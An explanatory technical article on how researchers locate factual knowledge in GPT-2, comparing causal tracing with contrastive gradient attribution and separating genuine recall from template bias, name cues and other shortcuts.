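# Locating factual knowledge in GPT-2, and telling recall of a fact from reliance on the prompt's wording

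## How GPT-2 completes a factual prompt, and four meanings of "where a fact is"

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it continues with "Paris". That fact is a by-product of training, so it must somehow lie in the model's weights, the roughly 1.5 billion numbers that training set. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work inside, have built various methods for finding where. Their results are hard to compare, partly because "where" has at least four meanings in this literature, and partly because a model can produce "Paris" without having learned where the Eiffel Tower stands.

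GPT-2 is tiny and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use it because it runs on modest hardware and its weights are public. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but held back the full version for fear of misuse, publishing it with code and weights only at the end of a staged release. Anyone with the weights can record every intermediate number the network computes, replace some of them, and run it again.

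GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gathered that text from about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to, and removed Wikipedia because so many test sets draw on it. Without the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower, GPT-2 presumably learned the tower's location from news stories, travel writing and similar text, where "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" appear near each other in varied sentences, many of which never state the location outright.

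### From the prompt to a probability

GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, has 48 layers. Before any layer runs, the software splits the prompt into tokens, the pieces of text that the model works with. There are 50,257 possible tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word is several. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows that "The Space Needle" becomes "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". "Eiffel" is also split, but "Tower" is a single token. This makes "Tower" the last subject token, meaning the last token in the name of the thing the prompt is about.

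Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers. The starting vector is the sum of an embedding, which depends on which token it is, and a position vector, which depends on where in the prompt it stands. From there every position has its own running vector, and each layer adds two things to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

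$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the MLP adds. These vectors are activations. They exist for one prompt and vanish when the run ends, whereas the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. A ten-token prompt produces 480 of the running vectors, one for each token at each layer.

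Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 25 attention heads. At the final "of", each head computes a weight for every token up to and including "of", takes a weighted mix of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at "of". This can bring in information from "Tower". Information never moves to earlier positions, so nothing at "Tower" can depend on the words after it.

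The MLP works on one position at a time:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma\!\left(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}\right)\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the vector, the matrix $W_{fc}$ expands it to 6,400 numbers (the layer's neurons), $\sigma$ sends most negative values close to zero, and $W_{proj}$ brings the result back to 1,600 numbers. Meng and colleagues treat this as a kind of lookup table, in which the pattern of active neurons is a key and $W_{proj}$ turns the key into a value. The value might be a set of properties of the Eiffel Tower.

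After layer 48 only the vector at the last position, the one at "of", counts for the prediction. The model rescales it and compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, which gives 50,257 raw scores, or logits. The logits $z$ become probabilities by

$$P(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Paris}}}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

so the ratio between the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" depends only on the gap between their two logits. A gap of 2 makes "Paris" about 7.4 times as likely as "Rome".

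Because of this design, whatever the network works out about the tower while processing its name can affect the answer only if attention carries it to "of" at some layer. The network also has no access to the relation, "is located in the city of", when it processes "Tower". It could retrieve general properties of the tower there (it is in Paris, it is iron, it is tall), but it has to pick out the city later, at positions where the relation is available. This second limit applies only when the subject comes first. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the relation precedes the name, so the network can combine the two at the last subject token.

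### Fact triples and CounterFact

Most of this research represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Paris). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model predicts the object. The template is the prompt without its subject, here "___ is located in the city of", which works equally well with the Louvre or the Space Needle.

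Such prompts usually come from CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built from ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts with several wordings for each relation. CounterFact has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects but only 749 different objects, so many records share the same answer. Every record has a true object and a false one. The false object comes from other facts with the same relation, so it is the same kind of thing as the true one. For example, the record for the location of Gazi University's headquarters has Ankara as the true object and Glasgow as the false one. A typical record also has two rewordings of the prompt and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the true object. For the Eiffel Tower, these could be about the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées.

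Meng and colleagues included the false objects to test edits, such as whether an edit could make the model say Glasgow. People who study unedited models have since used them as foils, fixed wrong answers to compare with the right ones. On a test set of 7,500 records, the unedited GPT-2 XL ranked the true object above the false one about 78% of the time. It would not necessarily have produced the true object in all those cases, since another word could have ranked above both.

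For experiments on recall, researchers therefore keep only the facts that a model "knows" by some working definition. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each prompt and kept the prompt if the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word. Across 1,000 such prompts, the average probability of the correct token was 27.0%, so a model can "know" a fact by this definition without giving the correct token a high probability.

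### Four questions about location

Someone who asks where GPT-2 keeps the Eiffel Tower's location could be asking any of these:

1. Which activations carry the information during this run?
2. Which computations does the answer depend on?
3. Which weights hold the association between the tower and Paris?
4. Which weights could one change to make the model give another answer?

These can have different answers, as a made-up but architecturally possible case shows. Suppose the MLP in layer 20 adds a component that points towards Paris to the vector at "Tower", and a head in layer 30 copies that component to "of".

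Each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at "Tower" carries the information from layer 20 through layer 48 unless a later layer cancels it. A classifier trained to detect "Paris" might succeed on all 29 of these vectors. But the head in layer 30 reads the output of layer 29. If no other head picks up the information afterwards, scrambling the vector at "Tower" from layer 30 onwards would not change the answer, so 19 of the 29 vectors carry the information without affecting the output. The answer does depend on the copying head, which may work the same way for thousands of other facts and hold nothing about Paris. It also depends on how earlier layers combined the fragments of "Eiffel" and the word "Tower" into one recognisable name.

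Identifying the computation that retrieves a fact doesn't establish which weights store it. The MLP in layer 20 applies the same two matrices to every token of every text, so the tower's association with Paris would be spread over numbers also used for the Louvre and Gazi University. The MLP's input also depends on learned weights. If layer 8 had already marked the tower as something French, the fact could be said to be in layer 8, in layer 20, or in both. An experiment on activations can establish that the answer passes through layer 20, but it can't by itself determine how much each of the weights that produced the input contributed.

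The most striking demonstrations concern where the answer can be changed. Meng and colleagues altered a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the edited model then placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. The new association evidently works from that matrix, but this doesn't show that the old one was ever there. In the made-up case, a strong enough push towards Rome from layer 12 or layer 25 could outweigh the push towards Paris from layer 20 and leave the weights behind the Paris association untouched. Hase and colleagues, working with GPT-J, a later open model with 28 layers, found that edits of this kind succeeded almost completely at every layer they tried except the last. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) go further and argue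 that a successful edit is little or no evidence that a behaviour is located at the edited place, although their experiments concern truthfulness in a different model, not facts in GPT-2.

Papers often move from one of these questions to the next without distinguishing them. For instance, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) fairly summarizes the standard view: recall of the Eiffel Tower's location depends disproportionately on a few mid-layer MLPs, these MLPs act as key-value memories, and an editor should therefore find the layer that encodes a fact and overwrite the value there. The first claim is about dependence, the second about storage, and the third about editing. Each may be true, but each needs its own evidence, and the experiments behind the first, which point to MLPs at the last subject token, don't provide that evidence for the other two.

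### Routes to a correct answer

All four questions presuppose that there is a fact to find. But "Paris" could come about in several ways:

- Exact recall. Training taught the model this particular triple, and the prompt's subject and relation together bring up the object.
- Association with the subject, whatever the relation. "Eiffel Tower" raises the score of "Paris" because the two so often occur together. A model with only this association would tend to say "Paris" even after "The half-size replica of the Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", where the answer is Las Vegas.
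- A name cue. Something on the surface of the name suggests the answer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that makes Kye Ji-Su a citizen of South Korea because of the form of the name.
- Prompt bias. The template favours an answer regardless of subject. Saynova and colleagues' example is "London" as the completion of "Adam Doe was born in". For the tower, the worry would be that "is located in the city of" already leans towards a few famous capitals.
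- Copying from the context. The answer is in the prompt already, either in an earlier sentence or inside the subject's own name, as in the CounterFact prompt "Apple A5 was created by".

Saynova and colleagues add guesswork, where the model outputs a token of the right type, such as the name of a city, and happens to be right. The model can't have copied the answer from the bare Eiffel Tower prompt, because "Paris" does not occur in it. But we can't tell from the output alone which of the other routes the model used.

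When Meng and colleagues looked at individual prompts, they found that GPT-2 XL's answer for where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the word "Madame". In another case, the model appeared to rely on the word "performing" to predict that someone played the piano. Both prompts were in their sample of known facts.

The routes can also work together. The final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added, so the template's usual completions, a French-looking name and a learned triple can each raise the logit of "Paris" in the same run. Asking which route produced the answer is then partly asking how much each contributed. For a given prompt, recall may contribute most of the increase and the other routes the rest.

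This also affects location, because different routes should leave traces in different places. A prediction based on the template can arise at the words "city of" with no contribution from "Tower", and a cue in a name may be on its first word rather than its last. Saynova and colleagues judge that 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL gets right probably involve such shortcuts. If a set of prompts mixes the routes, an average over the set combines their different locations.

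## Gradient attribution of a true answer against a false one

Gradients give a quick first estimate of which places in the network matter for an answer. For each number in a vector inside GPT-2, the gradient of the score of "Paris" is the rate at which the score would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Software computes the gradient by running the model forwards on the prompt, then working back from the score with the chain rule of calculus. One backward pass can yield the gradients at every token and layer.

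A gradient on its own only measures sensitivity. The score may be very sensitive to a number that happens to be zero in this run and so contributes nothing. Gradient × input, a standard attribution method, allows for this by multiplying each rate of change by the number's actual value. For a token with embedding $x_i$ and a candidate next token $y$ with score $q(y \mid x)$, the attribution is

$$S(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y \mid x) \cdot x_i$$

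where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A positive result suggests that the token raises the score of $y$, and a negative one that it lowers it.

This works less well for language models than for a classifier that sorts reviews into good and bad. A language model picks one token out of tens of thousands, and the choice has to satisfy grammar, topic and meaning. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives its highest score to the last word before the answer, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model gave "barking" a higher probability than "walking". In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the final "of" could likewise get a high score just because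 it makes a noun likely.

Yin and Neubig's remedy is to explain a preference between two tokens. They take the gradient of the target's score minus the score of a foil:

$$S^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\bigl(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\bigr) \cdot x_i$$

Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out in the difference. The word that stands out as favouring "barking" is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking". The explanation therefore depends on the foil, as it also will for facts.

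Yin and Neubig tested the idea on grammar, where they knew in advance which word ought to matter. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They took 12 of BLiMP's 67 sets, wrote rules to pick out the decisive word, and checked how highly each method ranked it for GPT-2 and for GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. Contrastive scores agreed with the rules better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the decisive word and the answer. In a separate user study, contrastive explanations helped people predict which of two words the model had preferred.

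Grammar can be used to check which words the method picks out, because "teenagers" should determine the choice between "themselves" and "herself". Nobody knows beforehand which layer should determine the choice between Paris and Rome, so a version of the method for layers has to be checked against another experiment on the same network.

### From words to layers

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, introduced such a version, which they call Contrastive Attribution Tracing. Inseq is their software library for attribution in text-generating models, and GPT-2 XL was one of two case studies they used to demonstrate it. For the Eiffel Tower, the procedure goes like this:

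1. Run the prompt through the model and record the activations at some layer $L$.
2. Subtract the probability of "Rome" from the probability of "Paris".
3. Work back from that difference, but stop at layer $L$ instead of going all the way to the input embeddings. This gives a gradient for each token's activation at that layer.
4. Multiply each activation by its gradient, entry by entry, and combine the 1,600 products into one score for that token and layer.
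5. Do the same for all 48 layers, which gives a grid of scores with one cell per token and layer.

The code in their appendix applies this to the output of each layer's MLP, not to the running vector. If the products are simply added up, the score for token $t$ is

$$A_t^{(L)} = \sum_{k=1}^{1600} m_{t,k}^{(L)}\; \frac{\partial\,\bigl(P(\text{Paris}) - P(\text{Rome})\bigr)}{\partial m_{t,k}^{(L)}}$$

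Sarti and colleagues averaged such scores over 1,000 CounterFact statements and compared the resulting heat map with one from Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, which corrupts the subject and then restores activations one place at a time. Both heat maps highlight an early site at the last subject token and the final token in the last layers. Sarti and colleagues conclude that their results "closely match" the original ones, but they base this on a visual comparison and give no correlation or other measure of the match.

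The two samples may also differ. Meng and colleagues traced only known facts, whereas the code in Sarti and colleagues' appendix loops over the dataset without filtering it. It therefore includes the roughly one in five records where GPT-2 XL gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. For those records, the method is used to explain a preference for the true object that the model doesn't have.

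The method's main attraction is how little computation it needs. Sarti and colleagues call it the most efficient way they know of to locate knowledge, because it takes only one forward and one backward pass. Causal tracing of a ten-token prompt restores each of 480 vectors separately, and Meng and colleagues repeated this with ten noise samples, for a total of 4,800 runs. The published script does more computation than the method requires. It handles the 48 layers one at a time, and Inseq's tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* shows the library running the model a second time to get the foil's probability. Neither is necessary in principle, since "Paris" and "Rome" are competing continuations of the same prompt and one run gives both probabilities. Even so, the script runs on a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

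Sarti and colleagues acknowledge that their method approximates importance and lacks the "causal guarantees" of patching. It does not change any activations to measure the effect on the output.

They also published heat maps for individual prompts, but those in the appendix cover only layers 23 to 48. In causal tracing, the effect of restoring the running vector at the last subject token peaks around layer 15, and the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaks around layer 17, so these maps omit the layers of most interest. Inseq's *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2*, a page of the library's documentation, also presents example plots as evidence that intermediate layers play a role in recall at the last subject token. A few selected examples can illustrate that claim, but they give little indication of how often a single prompt looks like the average.

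### What happens to the sign

A small made-up case shows what the arithmetic does. Suppose the activation at "Tower" had three numbers instead of 1,600, and that we use logits as the scores:

| Entry | Activation | Gradient for "Paris" | Gradient for "Rome" | Difference | Activation × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

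The ordinary score for "Paris" is 1.0 − 0.1 + 1.2 = 2.1. More than half of that comes from the third entry, which raises "Rome" just as much and might represent "the next word is a city". The third entry cancels out in the contrastive score, which is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0.

Now suppose another token has the activation (−2, 1, 3) and the same gradients. Its products are −0.8, −0.2 and 0, so its score is −1.0. This token favours Rome as strongly as "Tower" favours Paris, and summing the products preserves both the direction and the strength of that effect.

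According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, since version 0.3.3 Inseq has by default squared the products, added the squares and taken the square root (the L2 norm), then divided by the total so that the scores of all tokens sum to one. The scores "will now always be positive". In the example, both tokens have a norm of about 0.82 and end up with a score of 0.5, so the output no longer shows that one favours Paris and the other Rome. The previous default, a plain sum followed by rescaling, kept the sign.

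The documentation's GPT-2 script calls the aggregation function without any options, and the norm is still the default for gradient methods in Inseq's source code. Running the script as written therefore gives scores that show how strongly an activation bears on the choice between the two cities, but not which city it favours. It is less clear how Sarti and colleagues aggregated the scores for their published averages. They report using the L2 norm in their other case study, on gender bias in translation, but for GPT-2 the appendix leaves out the aggregation step "for brevity".

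The division by the total may be a bigger problem than the lost sign. Because the script processes each layer separately, the scores within each layer sum to one, and a layer whose MLP hardly affects the answer gets the same total as a layer that determines it. The saved scores can show which tokens matter most within a layer but not which layers matter most, which a method for locating knowledge is supposed to find. If the published averages used the same defaults, the bright region at the last subject token means that this token had a large share of each layer's total in that region.

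The use of probabilities instead of logits also weakens the contrast. The Inseq tutorial remarks that moving from logits to probabilities doesn't affect attribution scores. For a comparison between two tokens, that can't be right in general. A logit difference involves only the two tokens, but each probability depends on every logit in the vocabulary. Writing $P_a$ for the probability of the answer and $P_f$ for that of the foil, the sensitivities of $P_a - P_f$ to the two logits are

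$$\frac{\partial (P_a - P_f)}{\partial z_a} = P_a(1 - P_a + P_f), \qquad \frac{\partial (P_a - P_f)}{\partial z_f} = -P_f(1 + P_a - P_f)$$

Suppose "Paris" gets 27% and "Rome" 1%. The score's sensitivity is then about 0.200 to the logit of "Paris" and −0.013 to that of "Rome". All the sensitivities must sum to zero, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so the remaining −0.187 falls on the other 50,255 tokens. The score therefore mostly compares "Paris" with all the other tokens, including "London" and "the". The foil was meant to cancel the effect of any component that makes all cities more likely, but that effect no longer cancels. When the foil is improbable, contrastive attribution on probabilities comes close to ordinary attribution. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues,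 2024) describes a later version of the library that also offers a contrast of logits.

### A straight-line estimate of a curved function

Even with the signs kept and logits as the scores, activation × gradient is only an estimate. The aim is usually to measure how much the output would change if the activation were zero. The gradient is the slope of the output at the activation's current value, so multiplying it by the distance to zero gives the right answer only if the output is linear between that value and zero.

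It may not. Take a single activation $h$ and the output $f(h) = \tanh(3h)$, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1. At $h = 1$ the slope is

$$f'(1) = 3\,\bigl(1 - \tanh^2 3\bigr) \approx 0.03$$

so activation × gradient gives about 0.03. Setting $h$ to zero takes the output from about 0.995 to 0, a change more than thirty times as large. The activation accounts for practically the whole output, but on the flat part of the curve a small nudge makes no difference. Near zero the estimate is much better. At $h = 0.2$ it gives 0.43, against a true change of 0.54.

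GPT-2 has flat directions of its own, because its rescaling of the final vector gives practically the same result for a vector and for twice that vector. Shrinking the final vector towards zero therefore doesn't change the answer until the very end, and the slope in that direction is practically zero. Adding up activation × gradient for the running vector at "of" after layer 48 thus gives a score of about zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on that vector. The scores for individual MLP outputs don't vanish like this, because each output is only one part of the sum that the model rescales. But the rescaling, which occurs twice in every layer, still distorts them.

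Integrated gradients, a well-known method, gets around flat spots by averaging the slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual value, instead of using only the slope at that value. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, explains that the method can detect importance even where the gradient at the input is zero, and that its attributions add up exactly to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. For the tanh example with a baseline of zero, it gives the correct 0.995. The method requires many more gradient computations and a choice of baseline (zeros, an average embedding, unrelated text), which can change the scores dramatically, according to the notes.

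Integrated gradients are the better estimate, but they agreed less well with causal tracing when Meng and colleagues tried them on GPT-2 XL. In the supplement to their paper, they computed integrated gradients in 50 steps for individual running vectors, MLP outputs and attention outputs, on the same five prompts they had used to illustrate causal tracing. The maps were scattered and did not highlight the last subject token or the mid-layer MLPs.

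Surprisingly, the cruder gradient method reproduces the causal-tracing pattern and the more careful one does not. Two other differences between the comparisons could each explain this result. Meng and colleagues used no foil, so their scores include whatever makes any city likely. They also looked at single prompts, while Sarti and colleagues averaged over 1,000, and averaging can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in any one map. Running both gradient methods on the same prompts with the same foils would help identify the cause.

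### Agreement in another kind of model

The best numerical evidence that activation × gradient can find the same place as causal tracing comes from models quite unlike GPT-2. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared locating methods on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. They gave each model a factual prompt followed by eight blanks and kept the facts it got right. They then multiplied each MLP output by the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer at the first blank, summed the products for each token and layer, took the absolute value, and averaged over facts.

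The scores were highest at the last subject token, where they were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, as in causal tracing. Park and Jo then ranked groups of ten neighbouring layers by each method, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. They also set the MLP outputs in each group to zero and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell, which is the change that activation × gradient is meant to estimate. Ranking the groups by this drop gave a correlation with causal tracing of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream.

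These numbers are more informative than two similar-looking heat maps, and the knockout is a real intervention. Park and Jo call the gradient score a "local first-order estimate" and use the knockout as an independent check on the location. Their result suggests that, averaged over many facts, the straight-line error needn't spoil the ranking of layers. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effects, because a rank correlation ignores size. Neighbouring groups also share nine of their ten layers, so all the curves are bound to be smooth. The result is also no evidence for the contrastive part of Sarti and colleagues' method, since Park and Jo used no foil.

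Their prompts came from a set of facts that Meng and colleagues collected, apparently the same set in which Saynova and colleagues found many probable shortcuts. Other models may handle those prompts differently. Still, two methods can agree perfectly about where the answer depends on the subject's name without showing whether the model recalled a fact or followed a cue in that name.

### Only the answer varies

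Contrastive Attribution Tracing has the same difficulty, because it varies only the answer and keeps the subject and template fixed. If "is located in the city of" by itself favours Paris over Rome, that preference remains in the difference. So does the effect of a French-looking name, which would appear at the subject's tokens, where one would also expect a learned triple to appear. Attribution patching, a related method that multiplies gradients by the difference between the activations of two runs, allows the prompt to vary.

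The choice of foil affects which of these influences cancel. The code of Sarti and colleagues uses the example "The capital of Second Spanish Republic is", with Madrid as the true answer and Paris as the false one. Anything that suggests Spain will favour Madrid over Paris, including the word "Spanish" in the subject's name. With Barcelona as the foil, much of that influence should cancel, and more of what remained would concern which Spanish city was the capital. For the same reason, Lyon would be a stricter foil than Rome for the Eiffel Tower. CounterFact's construction does not ensure that its false objects are this close, so a high score may reflect only knowledge of the right country.

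A row's score on a heat map can reflect tokens other than the one that labels it. *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, an Alignment Forum post on causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, describes attention moving relevant information from early tokens into the last one, both when the model recalls a fact and when it completes a stock phrase. A high score in the row for "of" could therefore come from information about the tower, from the template, or from a combination of the two. The activation at "Tower" contains nothing from the template, but its score is that activation multiplied by the gradient, which depends on how the model uses the activation at later tokens.

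## How much of an answer the template gives by itself

If the template "is located in the city of" raises the logit of every city by 6 and that of Paris by a further 2, subtracting Rome's logit from Paris's removes the 6 but leaves the 2. The difference alone doesn't show whether those 2 points come from the template or from recall of a fact about the Eiffel Tower. Measuring the template's contribution requires running the model again with a different subject.

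### The subject, the template, and what needs both

Let $D(s,t)$ be the logit of the true answer minus the logit of the foil, for subject $s$ and template $t$. Choose a neutral subject $s_0$, such as "It", and a second template $t_0$ for comparison. Then

$$D(s,t) = B + S + T + I$$

where

$$\begin{aligned}
B &= D(s_0,t_0)\\
S &= D(s,t_0) - D(s_0,t_0)\\
T &= D(s_0,t) - D(s_0,t_0)\\
I &= D(s,t) - D(s,t_0) - D(s_0,t) + D(s_0,t_0)
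\end{aligned}$$

$B$ is a baseline preference for Paris, which might exist just because Paris is a popular answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports such a preference in multiple-choice tests of 22 models. $S$ is how much the Eiffel Tower adds to that preference with the comparison template, $T$ is how much the original template adds with the neutral subject, and $I$ is the extra preference that appears only when the Eiffel Tower and the original template occur together. Exact recall should contribute to $I$, because a fact triple links a subject to an object through one particular relation.

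The four parts add up to $D(s,t)$ by construction, so the equation holds for any network and proves nothing about GPT-2. The meaning of each part depends on the choice of $s_0$ and $t_0$.

In an invented example, two prompts both have $D = 5$, so the true answer is about 148 times as likely as the foil. Replacing the subject with "It", as in "It is located in the city of", lowers $D$ to 0.5 for the first prompt but only to 4.5 for the second. The subject therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points in the first prompt, while in the second the template alone favors the true answer almost as strongly as the full prompt does. Because $D$ is the same for both original prompts, only the run with the neutral subject reveals this difference.

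A large fall doesn't yet point to recall, since the neutral subject removes $S$ and $I$ together. This is where the second template helps. "The Eiffel Tower has a replica in the city of" also calls for a city, but the answer should not be Paris. Here are two invented ways in which the prompt that fell to 0.5 could behave:

| Value of $D$ | Loose association | Dependence on the relation |
|---|---|---|
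| "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| "It is located in the city of" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "The Eiffel Tower has a replica in the city of" | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| "It has a replica in the city of" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Part that needs both, $I$ | 0.3 | 4.0 |

With the loose association, the tower's name makes GPT-2 more likely to answer "Paris" almost regardless of the question. In the right-hand column, this effect mostly disappears when the question changes.

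For this comparison to work, the second template has to express a different relation. With a paraphrase such as "stands in the city of", a model that knows the fact would use it in both sentences, so the knowledge would end up in $S$ and $I$ would be close to zero. The calculation also gives every logit point equal weight, and an effect that is purely additive in logits can look like an interaction in probabilities. Finally, "It" must be neutral, which is harder to ensure than it seems.

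$I$ can also include more than recall of a fact. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three simple habits that a model could pick up from its training text: reproducing the object of a memorised sentence, giving the object that most often accompanies the template, and giving the object that most often accompanies the subject. The last two correspond roughly to $T$ and $S$. The first would contribute to $I$, because a memorised sentence contains both subject and template, but the model might fail if someone rephrased the question. A name cue can also contribute to $I$, because its usefulness can depend on the relation. For example, a Korean-sounding name is better evidence of someone's citizenship than of which instrument they play.

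Elazar and colleagues estimated that all three habits influence predictions in the 32 models they studied. They combined counts from the training text with an assumed diagram of what causes what. This let them avoid retraining the models, but their estimates are only as accurate as the diagram.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) gives direct evidence that some models combine subject and relation in the way that $I$ is meant to capture. Agarwal took the vector at the final token of a prompt about the language of Japan and inserted it into a run on a prompt about the capital of France. In the middle layers this tended to produce "French", which combines the relation from the first prompt with the country from the second. Across several kinds of prompt and four models, all newer than GPT-2, such combined answers appeared 79–86% of the time at the layer where they were most common, while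 the inserted prompt's own answer (here "Japanese") appeared at most 11% of the time.

But a large $S$ or $T$ doesn't mean the model lacks the fact. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) concludes from a small dataset that models recall facts by adding the contributions of several mechanisms, none of which is enough alone. If so, a template's bias toward Paris may be a normal part of how a model produces the answer even when it knows the fact.

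### What models answer when the subject is missing

Most of the evidence on prompt bias comes from BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns fact triples into sentences with the object blanked out, and found that BERT did surprisingly well on it. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) blanked out the subject too, so that BERT-large had to complete "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the 41 relations, its answer distribution correlated above 0.6 with the one it gave with the subjects included.

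They built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which has the same relations as LAMA, but every answer to a relation occurs equally often. For an average relation, the five most common correct answers cover 48% of the questions in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT's five most common predictions covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. It kept predicting the same few answers although they were now mostly wrong, and its accuracy dropped from 30.4% to 16.5%.

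This matters for how researchers choose templates. For the relation between a person and their place of work, the template "used to work in" scored 11% on LAMA, while "was born in" scored 40%. The second template describes the wrong relation, but the answers it makes most likely happen to match the answers in the test.

Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the template dominates the predictions and the subject has only a moderate influence looks too strong for the correct answers. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) calculated how well BERT-base would do on the same two tests if it always gave the answer favoured most by the template alone. With hand-written templates, it would get 5.2% of LAMA and 1.1% of WIKI-UNI right, compared with 37.1% and 20.0% when the prompts included the subjects. At least 86% of BERT's correct answers on LAMA and about 95% on WIKI-UNI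 therefore differed from the answer the template favoured. The subject must have changed the outcome in those cases, though it may have done so through a name cue.

Xu and colleagues also tried to correct for the bias. They subtracted the model's final vector for the prompt without a subject from its final vector for the full prompt, and let the model choose an answer from the difference. Since the last step from vector to logits is linear, the corrected preference between two answers is

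$$D(s,t) - D(s_0,t)$$

which is the fall that the neutral-subject test measures. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) arrives at practically the same quantity from another direction. It divides the probability of an answer given the full prompt by its probability given a short string, usually just the prompt's ending. Taking logarithms and subtracting the foil gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Paris}\mid s,t)}{P(\text{Paris}\mid t)} - \log\frac{P(\text{Rome}\mid s,t)}{P(\text{Rome}\mid t)} = D(s,t) - D(\varnothing,t)$$

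where $\varnothing$ stands for no subject at all.

The correction raised BERT-base's score on WIKI-UNI from 20.0% to 24.2% and lowered its score on LAMA from 37.1% to 32.4%. Llama 2 7B, which continues text as GPT-2 does, rose from 27.5% to 31.9% on WIKI-UNI and fell from 51.9% to 48.4% on LAMA. The gains show that a template can lead a model to answer wrongly when it knows the fact, as well as to answer correctly when it doesn't. For example, with the subject blanked out of "is affiliated with the ___ religion", BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%, and it also answered "Christian" when the subject was Albanians. After the correction, it answered "Muslim" for Albanians.

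Xu and colleagues interpret the losses on LAMA as accuracy that the model owed to the template. Most of the lost answers were indeed ones that the template favoured. But the subtraction can also discard an answer that the model knew. The top answer after the subtraction is the candidate whose score the subject raises most. A French-looking name might raise Lyon, which started low, more than Paris, which was already high.

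The choice of neutral subject is a weak point of these methods. Xu and colleagues used BERT's own symbol for a blank and concede that this may not be the best estimate. GPT-2 has no such symbol, so Saynova and colleagues used pronouns and phrases such as "The organisation". That works for "It is the capital city of". However, their neutral prompts for where an organisation was founded mostly produced years, so any preference the template had for London over other cities would not have shown up near the top of the list. *Task Calibration* (2024) warns that supposedly content-free text can introduce its own biases, and *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023) found that corrections of this type, using an empty input as the baseline, did not improve the choice of answer on most of 13 datasets. Those were not tests of factual recall, but they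 are a reason to check whether a result holds across several neutral subjects.

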